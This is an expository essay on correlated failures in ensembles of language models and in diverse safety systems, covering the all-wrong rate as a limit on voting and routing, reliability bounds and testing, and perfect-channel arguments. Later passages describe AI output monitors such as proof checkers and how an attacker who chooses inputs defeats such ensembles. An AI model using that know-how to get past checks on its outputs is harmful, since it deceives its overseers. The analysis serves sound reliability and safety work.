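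The all-wrong rate β, the share of demands on which every model in a pool fails, limits the accuracy of any system that outputs one of the models' own answers. Majority votes work this way, as do *routers*, which pick one model for each question, and *cascades*, which run a cheap model first and pass the question to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. The limit also applies to a debate between models if the final answer is one that a member gave.

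The proof is short. If every answer to a question is wrong, the system's choice is wrong too. The system therefore fails on at least a share β of the demands, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

To reach this limit, a system would have to pick a right answer whenever any model gives one, which would make it a 1-out-of-n system with perfect selection. Selection is easy in a reactor because engineers know in advance that shutting down is the safe action, so they can let either computer trigger it. A system that answers questions has to work out which of several conflicting answers to trust.

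Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint by a single author at a company called KAIKAKU, applies this ceiling to language models and credits it to earlier research on classifiers. The most that selection can add to the best single model is

(1 − β) − accuracy of the best model = P(the best model is wrong) − β.

If the best model fails on 10% of questions and all the models fail together on 3%, perfect selection would raise accuracy seven percentage points above the best model's. A low β means only that there is room for improvement, and a real voter or router may achieve little of it.

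The ceiling does not apply to a system that can produce an answer no member gave. Estimates of 90 and 110 are both wrong if the true value is 100, but their average is right. A model might also read several flawed proofs and write a correct one.

### A share of demands that defeats every model

The *common-shock model* is a simple way to represent failures that more models can't remove. A share π of demands defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. For m models,

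β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

As m grows, the second term disappears and β approaches π.

This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with two levels of difficulty. θ equals 1 on a share π of the demands and equals a on the rest, so the formula above gives the average of θᵐ.

Suppose that π is 0.05 and a is 0.2. A single model fails on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of demands. Three models all fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 5.8% of demands, and ten models all fail on about 5.0%. If models with the same 24% failure rate failed independently, three would all fail on about 1.4% of demands and ten on fewer than one in a million. Under the common-shock model, the fourth to tenth models together reduce β by less than one percentage point.

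The correlation between two models' failures is a poor indicator of this. Both models fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8% of demands, compared with 5.8% under independence, so the correlation is only 0.17. The average pair on each of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied had a correlation of roughly 0.4.

The formula is the same whether the demands are too hard for all the models, the models have all learned the same mistake, or the answer key is wrong.

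### Why pairwise correlations cannot determine β

For two models, β is the joint failure rate, which can be calculated from their separate failure rates and their correlation. For three or more models, pairwise figures do not determine β. Chen's proof uses an example that amounts to two pools of three models, with each model answering the same four equally likely questions.

| Question | Models that fail in pool 1 | Models that fail in pool 2 |
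|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one. Every pair's joint failure rate is therefore ¼, which equals the product of the two models' separate rates, so all the correlations are zero. But β is zero in pool 1 and ¼ in pool 2. Chen doesn't claim this as a new mathematical result. Pairwise figures do set an upper limit on β, because all the models can't fail together more often than any two of them do.

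The pool with the higher β does better in a majority vote. The vote fails on three questions in pool 1 and on one in pool 2. For any three models,

P(at least two fail) = P(A and B fail) + P(A and C fail) + P(B and C fail) − 2β.

The three pair probabilities count each failure of all three models three times, so the probability that the vote fails is their sum minus twice the probability that all three fail. If the pair probabilities stay the same, a higher β means the joint failures fall on fewer questions, so the vote fails less often. A low β therefore doesn't show that a vote will work well.

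The same uncertainty affects larger votes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of systems that run several AI agents, shows that the models' failure rate and the correlation between their failures put limits on how often a very large vote fails but don't determine the exact rate. The next table gives new calculations for three imaginary populations of models. In each, a single model fails on 24% of demands and the correlation between two models' failures is 0.17.

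| | Common shock | Beta distribution | Worst case for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models both fail | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten models all fail | 5.0% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| A very large majority vote fails | 5% | 9.5% | 31% |

The second column uses the smooth distribution of difficulty that Nicola and Goyal proposed. In the third column, θ is just above one half on 31% of demands and about 0.12 on the rest. A majority vote among many models fails on nearly all of that 31%, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave, although ten models almost never all fail on the same demand. A developer who knows only the failure rate and the correlation can't tell which column applies.

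### Seventeen questions that 67 models missed

Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main result comes from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had answered, so β was 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, and perfect selection would have scored 94.8%.

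Chen then used a *single-factor Gaussian copula* to check whether pairwise correlations would have predicted this. Financial analysts use the same formula to estimate how often many borrowers default together. The formula gives each model a hidden score on each question. Part of the score is common to all the models and the rest is specific to one model, and a model fails if its score is too low. Chen set the correlation between hidden scores to 0.78 to match how often pairs of models failed together. The formula then predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the questions.

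The observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%, and a different formula that assigns a higher probability to extreme joint failures raised it to 2.6%. In random subsets of the pool, the ratio of observed to predicted failures grew from 1 for two models to 2.5 for all 67, as it would if some questions caused every model to fail.

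The size of the excess depends heavily on which type of correlation the prediction uses. The models' records of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.53. Using that figure for the hidden scores lowers the prediction to 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times as high as predicted. Chen admits making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, had already used the Gaussian formula to find a limit for majority votes. If each model fails with probability e, below one half, and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, a very large vote fails with probability

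Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With e = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, for example, voting reduces the failure rate from 30% to about 23%, however many models take part. Chen presents the MATH-500 result as a disagreement with Turkmen and colleagues, but their limit is for votes, whereas β is for perfect selection. Under the Gaussian formula, β approaches zero as models are added, even though the vote's failure rate does not.

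The 17 questions also don't prove that β has a floor. If one possible model in a hundred could solve a certain question, a random pool of 67 would still miss it about half the time (0.99⁶⁷ ≈ 0.51). Chen's pool also left out "thinking" variants, which work through a problem at length before they answer and might have solved some of the 17.

### How precise is a rate based on 17 failures?

The whole pool would probably not fail on exactly 17 of another 330 questions of the same kind, so Chen gives a 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* of 3.0% to 8.1% for the failure rate.

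The method treats the number of all-wrong questions as a binomial count, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The lower end of the interval is the value of β at which 17 or more all-wrong questions would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which 17 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Such an interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. Simpler formulas can fall short of 95% when failures are rare.

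The method also works if no failures occur. If all the models never failed together on 130 questions, the upper limit is the solution of

(1 − β)¹³⁰ = 0.025,

which is about 2.8%. A clean record on 130 questions is thus compatible with a failure of the whole pool about once in 36 questions.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the questions were drawn independently from the demand profile, but Chen used only questions that every model had completed, which may be easier or harder than the rest. It also assumes that the grader made no mistakes.

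### The same questions without answer options

When 52 of Chen's models answered 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and put the questions to 18 models. A panel of five language models judged the answers, and no model judged its own. All 18 models failed ten of the 79 questions that had a complete set of answers, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Among the models and questions common to both tests, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

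Guessing explains at least part of the difference, because lucky guesses hide more joint failures in a large pool than in a pair. If 18 models guess at random among four options, all of them are wrong only about 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸), and for 52 models the chance is less than one in a million. A perfect selector's score would include those lucky guesses, but no real selector could pick them out.

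The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The two pools had different numbers of models, and all the models in a smaller pool fail together more often. The result also depends on how many judges had to approve an answer. Chen required a majority. If one judge's approval had been enough, all 18 models would have failed on three questions instead of ten, and if approval had to be unanimous, they would have failed on 19. Depending on the rule, β is between 4% and 24%.

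### Could wrong answer keys produce these failures?

Wrong answer keys can raise β, as well as making a pair of models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. In the common-shock model, a question with a wrong key counts towards π, and a better model can't reduce that contribution. Multiple choice can hide the problem, because a weak model may pick the faulty official answer by accident. That is much less likely when models write their own answers.

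A research group at NYU concluded in a blog post that some questions in GPQA's Diamond set probably contain mistakes, and put the rate in the larger, less selective set at up to 26%. Some of Chen's ten questions may therefore have wrong answers in the key, and others may have become ambiguous when Chen removed the answer options.

Graders make mistakes too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker rejected correct answers to 52 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. In one case, it rejected a probability of 0.028672 because the answer key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that the way a grader extracts the final answer can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to ten percentage points.

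A formatting problem of this kind is less likely to affect a whole pool, because one model that writes the fraction is enough to keep the question out of β. The grader would produce an all-wrong question only if it rejected every form in which the 67 models wrote the right answer.

Chen did check the graders. An early version had misread wordy answers and lowered one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so Chen graded all the answers again with a better method. Chen also corrected for answers that had run out of space. However, the paper reports no audit of the MATH-500 answer key. If ten of the 17 all-wrong questions had wrong keys, the observed rate would drop to 2.1%, the same as the prediction. (The prediction would drop as well, because the correlations between pairs would be lower.)

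On a second set, limited to the hardest level of the same mathematics problems, the all-wrong rate was slightly lower, at 4.4% (13 of 298). The difference is well within chance, but one might have expected more such failures on harder problems.

Chen's programming test is better protected against wrong answer keys, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the grader's tests. Eighteen models attempted 63 of these problems, and five (7.9%) were solved by none of them. The interval is wide (2.6% to 17.6%) but excludes zero, so at least some failures of a whole pool seem to be real. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) supports this view. On most of the benchmarks it examined, bad questions or labels caused most of the models' apparent errors, but almost every model still made real mistakes after the researchers removed the faulty items.

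An audit can begin with the questions on which models give unexpected answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of these, 81% had wrong labels or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of difficult mathematical questions, sent every question that no model had solved back to its author for another review.

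In the study of Colombian law, all 15 models failed on five of 305 multiple-choice questions, or 1.6% (95% interval about 0.5% to 3.8%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a likely cause for each. On two, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific option instead. Another depended on a government resolution the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Perhaps only the first two were fair tests of the models' ability.

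### When a vote beats its best member

Suppose that A is the best of three models and B and C are the others. A vote changes A's answer only when B and C agree against it. The gain over A is therefore

P(A is wrong, B and C are right) − P(A is right, B and C are wrong),

if two wrong answers always outvote a right one. (As *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* notes, this is the pessimistic case for open-ended questions.)

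A majority vote of three models can fail more often than its best member, even if all the failures are independent. If A is the best model, the vote fails less often than A only if A's odds of failing are higher than B's odds multiplied by C's. For example, if B and C each fail on 20% of questions, their odds of failing are 1 to 4, and the product is 1 to 16. The vote then helps only if A fails on more than one question in 17, or about 5.9%. If A fails on 5%, voting with B and C raises the failure rate to 5.6%.

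Dependence can rule out any improvement over A. The vote cannot beat A if, whenever A fails, at least one of the other two models also fails. If both always fail when A does, even perfect selection cannot beat A, because β equals A's failure rate.

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Gemini answered about 29 questions wrongly and the vote about 48, so the vote must have overturned at least 19 of Gemini's right answers.

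The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the majority vote did better than eleven of them, so someone who had to pick a model blindly would have done better with the vote. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help, which is true here for a user who already knows which model is best. Weak members alone don't explain why the vote scored below Gemini. If models of this average accuracy failed independently, a vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time.

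In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in medicine. They tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and ran votes with four different groups of three. On average, a group's vote was slightly less accurate than its best model. On at least two of the questions, all 34 models answered incorrectly.

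They also counted *synchronised failures*, in which all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer. A doctor looking at such a vote would see no sign that the answer is doubtful. Synchronised failures occurred on 5.9% of questions on average when the models worked from memory, and on 6.5% when they also received passages from a radiology website.

The group of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate. With the passages, its vote's failure rate fell from 14.5% to 13.0%, but synchronised failures rose from 7.0% to 9.0%, so the share of the vote's errors that were unanimous rose from about half to more than two thirds. The three models had read the same passages, which could be a shared cause of failure. But in a group of three Qwen models, the same change reduced synchronised failures from 7.5% to 5.5%, so shared passages don't always increase them.

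Voting is more likely to help when the members are about equally good. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that decided how bets on real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their failures had been independent, a vote could have reached about 91%, but it improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. The models often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was incomplete or misleading.

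Chen compared the vote of each of the 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models with that trio's best member. On average, the vote scored ten percentage points below the best member on a harder set of questions and two points below on an easier mixture. Most of these trios combined models of unequal quality.

In a separate test, Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Combining answers from three different models was more accurate than combining three answers from the best one, by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and there was a gain in all 60 of the ways Chen divided the data. The correlation between failures was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model, which fits the idea that different models correct more of each other's mistakes. But the gain is small and comes from a single group of models, and the gain in a similar test on MATH-500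 was two points, which could have been due to chance.

A router prevents weaker models from outvoting a strong one, but it has to identify when another model would do better. On Chen's easier mixture of questions, the best model scored 92.3%, and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. A router trained on the wording of the questions captured about 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero. Two trained routers that were more powerful did worse than using the best model every time. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose among them, and it sent every question to the best model.

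## Putting a number on a particular ensemble, and the assumptions behind it

A developer who has picked three models wants to know how often those three will fail. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives an average over the versions a process might have produced, and published measurements describe other people's ensembles. In *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (1998) looked instead for ways to predict the reliability of one specific pair of versions.

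### The average pair and the pair one has

In the five-demand example of the Eckhardt–Lee model, two randomly drawn programs fail together with an average probability of 0.0037. The pairs that could turn up are very different from each other:

| Programs in the pair | Chance of getting such a pair | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| D and one of the others | 42% | 0 |
| D twice | 9% | 0.0005 |
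| A and either B or C | 12% | 0.0045 |
| A twice | 1% | 0.0055 |
| Only B and C, in any combination | 36% | 0.0085 |

Suppose a customer needs a system that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The average failure rate is nearly four times that limit, but 51% of the pairs meet the requirement, compared with 30% of single programs. However, 36% of the pairs fail more than twice as often as the average.

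Adding a second version may improve the chance of meeting a reliability requirement more than it improves the average failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a case in which it only halves the average, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but cuts the failure probability that 99% of systems stay below from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the good versions all share a few faults, while the extra faults in the bad versions affect different demands. A second version would then help little if the first is good, but a lot if the first is bad.

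Real systems vary just as much. Bishop reports that 60% to 80% of the possible trios of NASA's programs outvoted every failure, depending on the operating mode, but a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. Bishop also describes a reactor protection program, written by teams in England, Norway and Finland, in which some pairs of faults never caused a joint failure. The program's output was a single yes or no, and one fault could only produce a wrong yes while the other could only produce a wrong no, so the two versions were never wrong together. Two AI judges would have the same advantage if one erred only by accepting bad answers and the other only by rejecting good ones, though someone would still have to decide which to believe when they disagreed.

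For two finished versions, the difficulty functions are no longer needed. Let ωA(x) be 1 if version A fails on demand x and 0 if it doesn't, and define ωB(x) in the same way. Then

P(both fail) = pA pB + Cov(ωA, ωB).

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, but it describes only these two versions. Anyone who knew both functions could simply add up the probabilities of the shared failures. In practice, people know at best how often each version fails overall and on certain kinds of demand.

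### Limits that do not assume independence

Two versions can't fail together more often than either one fails alone, so

P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of pA and pB.

If model A fails on 4% of prompts and model B on 3.7%, they could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 3.7% of prompts. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 0.15%.

For a majority vote of three models, the separate failure rates guarantee even less. Every failed vote involves at least two failures by its members, so

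P(vote fails) ≤ (pA + pB + pC) / 2.

A majority vote among three models that each fail on 4% of prompts could fail on 6% of them, if every failure of one model coincided with a failure of exactly one other.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) show in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* that knowing separate failure rates for different classes of demand makes tighter limits possible. The next table shows the method applied to two models with invented failure rates.

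| Class of prompt | Share of prompts | A fails | B fails | Both fail, at most | Both fail, if independent within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 80% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Calculations | 15% | 20% | 4% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Long documents | 5% | 4% | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| All prompts | 100% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Within each class, the two models cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. Averaging this limit over the classes gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the rate of joint failure, less than half the 3.7% bound calculated from the models' overall failure rates.

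The 0.2% in the last column is probably too optimistic. Each class still contains easier and harder prompts, so Eckhardt and Lee's argument also applies within each class. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this figure as a "claim limit", the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for the pair without direct evidence. The true figure probably lies between 0.2% and 1.6%.

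With the NASA data, Littlewood and colleagues found that the upper limit on the joint failure rate was sometimes lower than the product of the two overall failure rates. This can happen when two versions have opposite weaknesses. Suppose the demands are split into two equal halves, and A fails on 20% of the first half and 0.1% of the second, while B does the reverse. Each fails on about 10% of demands overall, so the product is about 1%, but they can't fail together on more than 0.1%.

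Dividing the demands into smaller classes can tighten the limit, but each class then needs its own tests. If a model makes no mistakes on 20 prompts from a class, its failure rate there could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. When failures are few, an assessor should therefore use upper confidence limits in the table instead of the observed rates, even though this raises the limit for the system. For protection systems with one hardware channel and one computer channel, *Conservative bound for probability of failure* (2013) assumes that failure probability is spread over the classes in whatever way makes the system fail most often.

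### Testing the ensemble as a whole

The most direct method is to run the whole ensemble, including the voter, on demands drawn from the profile and count the failures. This requires no assumption about how the models' failures are related.

A system with failure probability p handles n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 4,600 demands needed for 99% confidence in a limit of one failure in 1,000 are the length of test that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 1% of the time:

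0.999ⁿ = 0.01, so n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600.

A limit of one in 10,000 requires ten times as many demands. A test that allows one failure has to be longer, at about 6,600 demands for the one-in-1,000 limit.

Tests this long are useful only for systems that hardly ever fail. Many of the ensembles researchers have measured fail on several per cent of questions, and a much shorter test is enough to estimate that rate. For instance, 20 failures in 1,000 prompts give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%.

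The 99% means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 1% chance of passing, not that this system is 99% likely to be good enough. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, give an example where the difference matters. Channel A passes 100 test demands on its own, and a 1-out-of-2 system made of A and B passes 50. The confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 is 9.5% for A but 4.9% for the pair, even though the pair cannot be less reliable than A.

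They prefer Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results. The result is a probability that can be used in further calculations. For example, if all failure probabilities from zero to one are equally likely under the prior, a system that has handled 4,600 demands without a failure has only an even chance of handling another 4,600 without one.

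A tester can also record which channel failed on each demand. If the channels often failed separately but never together, this record may justify a stronger claim about joint failure than the absence of joint failures alone, depending on the prior. With a Dirichlet prior, a common and convenient choice, the extra data make no difference.

The calculation also assumes that the demands are independent. Popov and Strigini considered control software, where a failure in one run makes a failure in the next more likely. AI agents have a similar problem, because a mistake early in a task can spoil the later steps. An agent that completes 92 tasks of 50 steps each should therefore be counted as facing 92 demands, not 4,600. Littlewood and colleagues likewise recommend counting a whole aircraft flight as one demand.

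### When the models keep changing

A repair can introduce a fault worse than the original. Littlewood and colleagues therefore recommend treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free demands since the repair. The same caution applies to an AI model that replaces an older one, and arguably to any change in the ensemble's instructions or in the documents it can access.

Suppose a developer replaces each of three models every six months, on evenly spaced dates, so that the ensemble changes every two months. To complete 4,600 demands in the first six days after a change, the developer would have to run and check about 770 a day. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 7,700 a day.

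Running that many prompts is easy, but checking the answers may be hard. If an expert needs ten minutes for each answer, checking 46,000 answers takes more than four years of full-time work, to test an ensemble that lasts two months. A language model could grade the answers, but it might miss errors it shares with the ensemble.

Some evidence still applies after a model is replaced. A 1-out-of-2 system can't fail more often than the model that stays, so that model's record still gives an upper limit on the new pair's failure rate. A majority vote of three with one new member fails only if at least one of the two remaining models fails, so the sum of their failure rates is still an upper limit, though it may be higher than either rate alone.

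If a system is too large to test for long as a whole, a developer can test its parts instead. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a limit on the whole system's probability of failure from failure-free tests of its components. A developer might also extrapolate from the reliability of earlier models, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that such forecasts fail if the development process changes, and that they assume the latest change was not an unlucky one.

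### A second channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which an assessor may multiply two probabilities after all. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, and the regulator accepted a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

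Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. A's probability of failure on demand is pA. The probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail dangerously on at least one possible demand, is qB.

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because either channel can shut the reactor down. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

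P(system fails) ≤ pA × qB.

Multiplying is valid here because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. A failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, and an imperfect B is more likely to fail on a hard demand too, but A's failure doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Testing can establish A's failure rate, while confidence that B is perfect comes from its simplicity, from mathematical proofs and from tests without any failures, since a single failure would show that B is imperfect.

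Nobody knows pA or qB exactly, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about them will not be independent. An assessor who sees A fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and therefore trust B less.

For example, suppose the project was equally likely to have been careful or careless. If it was careful, pA is 0.0002 and qB is 0.002. If it was careless, both are nine times as high. The assessor should multiply pA by qB in each case and then average the two products, which gives 1.64 in 100,000. Multiplying the averages, 0.001 and 0.01, gives only 1 in 100,000.

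Littlewood and Rushby allow for such doubts by adding C, the probability that a mistake common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement, makes the system certain to fail. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × qB.

They suggest a C of one in 100,000, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common causes in British civil nuclear systems. The system's limit is then about two in 100,000. Improving B further would make little difference. If qB fell from 1% to 0.01%, the product would fall to one in ten million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000.

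Littlewood and Povyakalo offer an alternative in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (2013). Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that qB is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

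A more practical objection is that B can be free of faults and still do the wrong thing, because its designers gave it the wrong rule. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor had been designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, reset part of the electronics that served the displays.

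The arrangement also needs a safe action that either channel can take, such as shutting down a reactor. In an aircraft, a false alarm can be dangerous, as the loss of the displays showed.

### Which AI systems could have such a channel

A proof checker is probably the clearest example for AI. A language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks that every step follows the rules. The checker doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be simple enough for people to examine thoroughly. If 10% of the model's proofs are wrong, and the checker has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a fault, the probability of accepting a wrong proof is at most one in 100,000.

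Most people ask questions in ordinary language, however, and someone has to translate them into formal statements. If 2% of the translations are wrong, the system may prove the wrong theorem on up to 2% of questions, and a perfect checker would accept those proofs. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about monitors. A monitor's rule may match what people care about on some demands but not on others, so the rule itself has a failure rate, which a better checker does not reduce.

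Other AI systems could use a simple, formally verified rule. A program might block any payment above a certain amount, any prescription above the maximum dose or any robot movement above a set speed. Such a rule prevents only the failures it covers, so a dose limit will not catch a prescription for the wrong drug. Rules like these also can't supply the right answer, so the system needs a safe fallback when an action is blocked, such as asking a person.

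A second large model does not qualify as a perfect channel, because it almost certainly fails on some prompts. That makes qB practically 1, so the limit pA × qB is no better than A's own failure rate. A short set of tests for computer code doesn't qualify either, since many of the programs that passed Nogueira and colleagues' basic tests failed later ones.

### When the mix of demands changes

All these failure rates depend on the demand profile. In the five-demand example, the four demands that can cause failures make up 1% of the traffic. If they become ten times as common, in the same proportions, a single version's failure probability rises from 0.0058 to 0.058, and a pair's rises from 0.0037 to 0.037. The pair then fails 11 times as often as independence predicts, down from 110, even though it has become less reliable.

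With a separate failure rate for each class of demand, an evaluator can recalculate the limit for a new mix. For the two models in the earlier table, if long documents rise from 5% to 25% of prompts and routine questions fall from 80% to 60%, B's failure rate rises from 3.7% to 9.3%. The upper limit for the pair rises only from 1.6% to 2.2%, because A is good at long documents. The recalculation is valid only if the new long documents are similar to the old ones.

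A successful test of the whole system gives less protection against such a change. Among 4,600 test demands, only about 46 come from a class that makes up 1% of the traffic. A system could fail on 10% of that class and still meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 overall. If the class grew to 10% of the traffic, the system would fail on at least one demand in 100. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate confidence limits when the profile in use differs from the test profile.

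Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the demands. In the five-demand example, an attacker who always submits demand 4 defeats a randomly drawn pair 49% of the time (0.7²). A majority vote of three would fail 78% of the time, more often than a single program, which fails 70% of the time. An attacker who can try all five demands needs only one on which both programs fail, and 58% of pairs have one. For example, two copies of program D fail together only once in 2,000 ordinary demands, but they fail every time someone submits demand 5.

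Estimates from ordinary traffic therefore apply only to accidental failures on a known profile, not to unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. An input designed to defeat one model may also defeat others, even if accidental joint failures are rare.

A perfect second channel would still work under attack, because it handles every demand correctly. But if an attacker can make channel A fail at will, pA is effectively 1, so multiplying by it no longer lowers the limit for the system. The limit is then the chance that B is imperfect. In the example with a 1% chance of imperfection, it rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, even without counting mistakes common to both channels.
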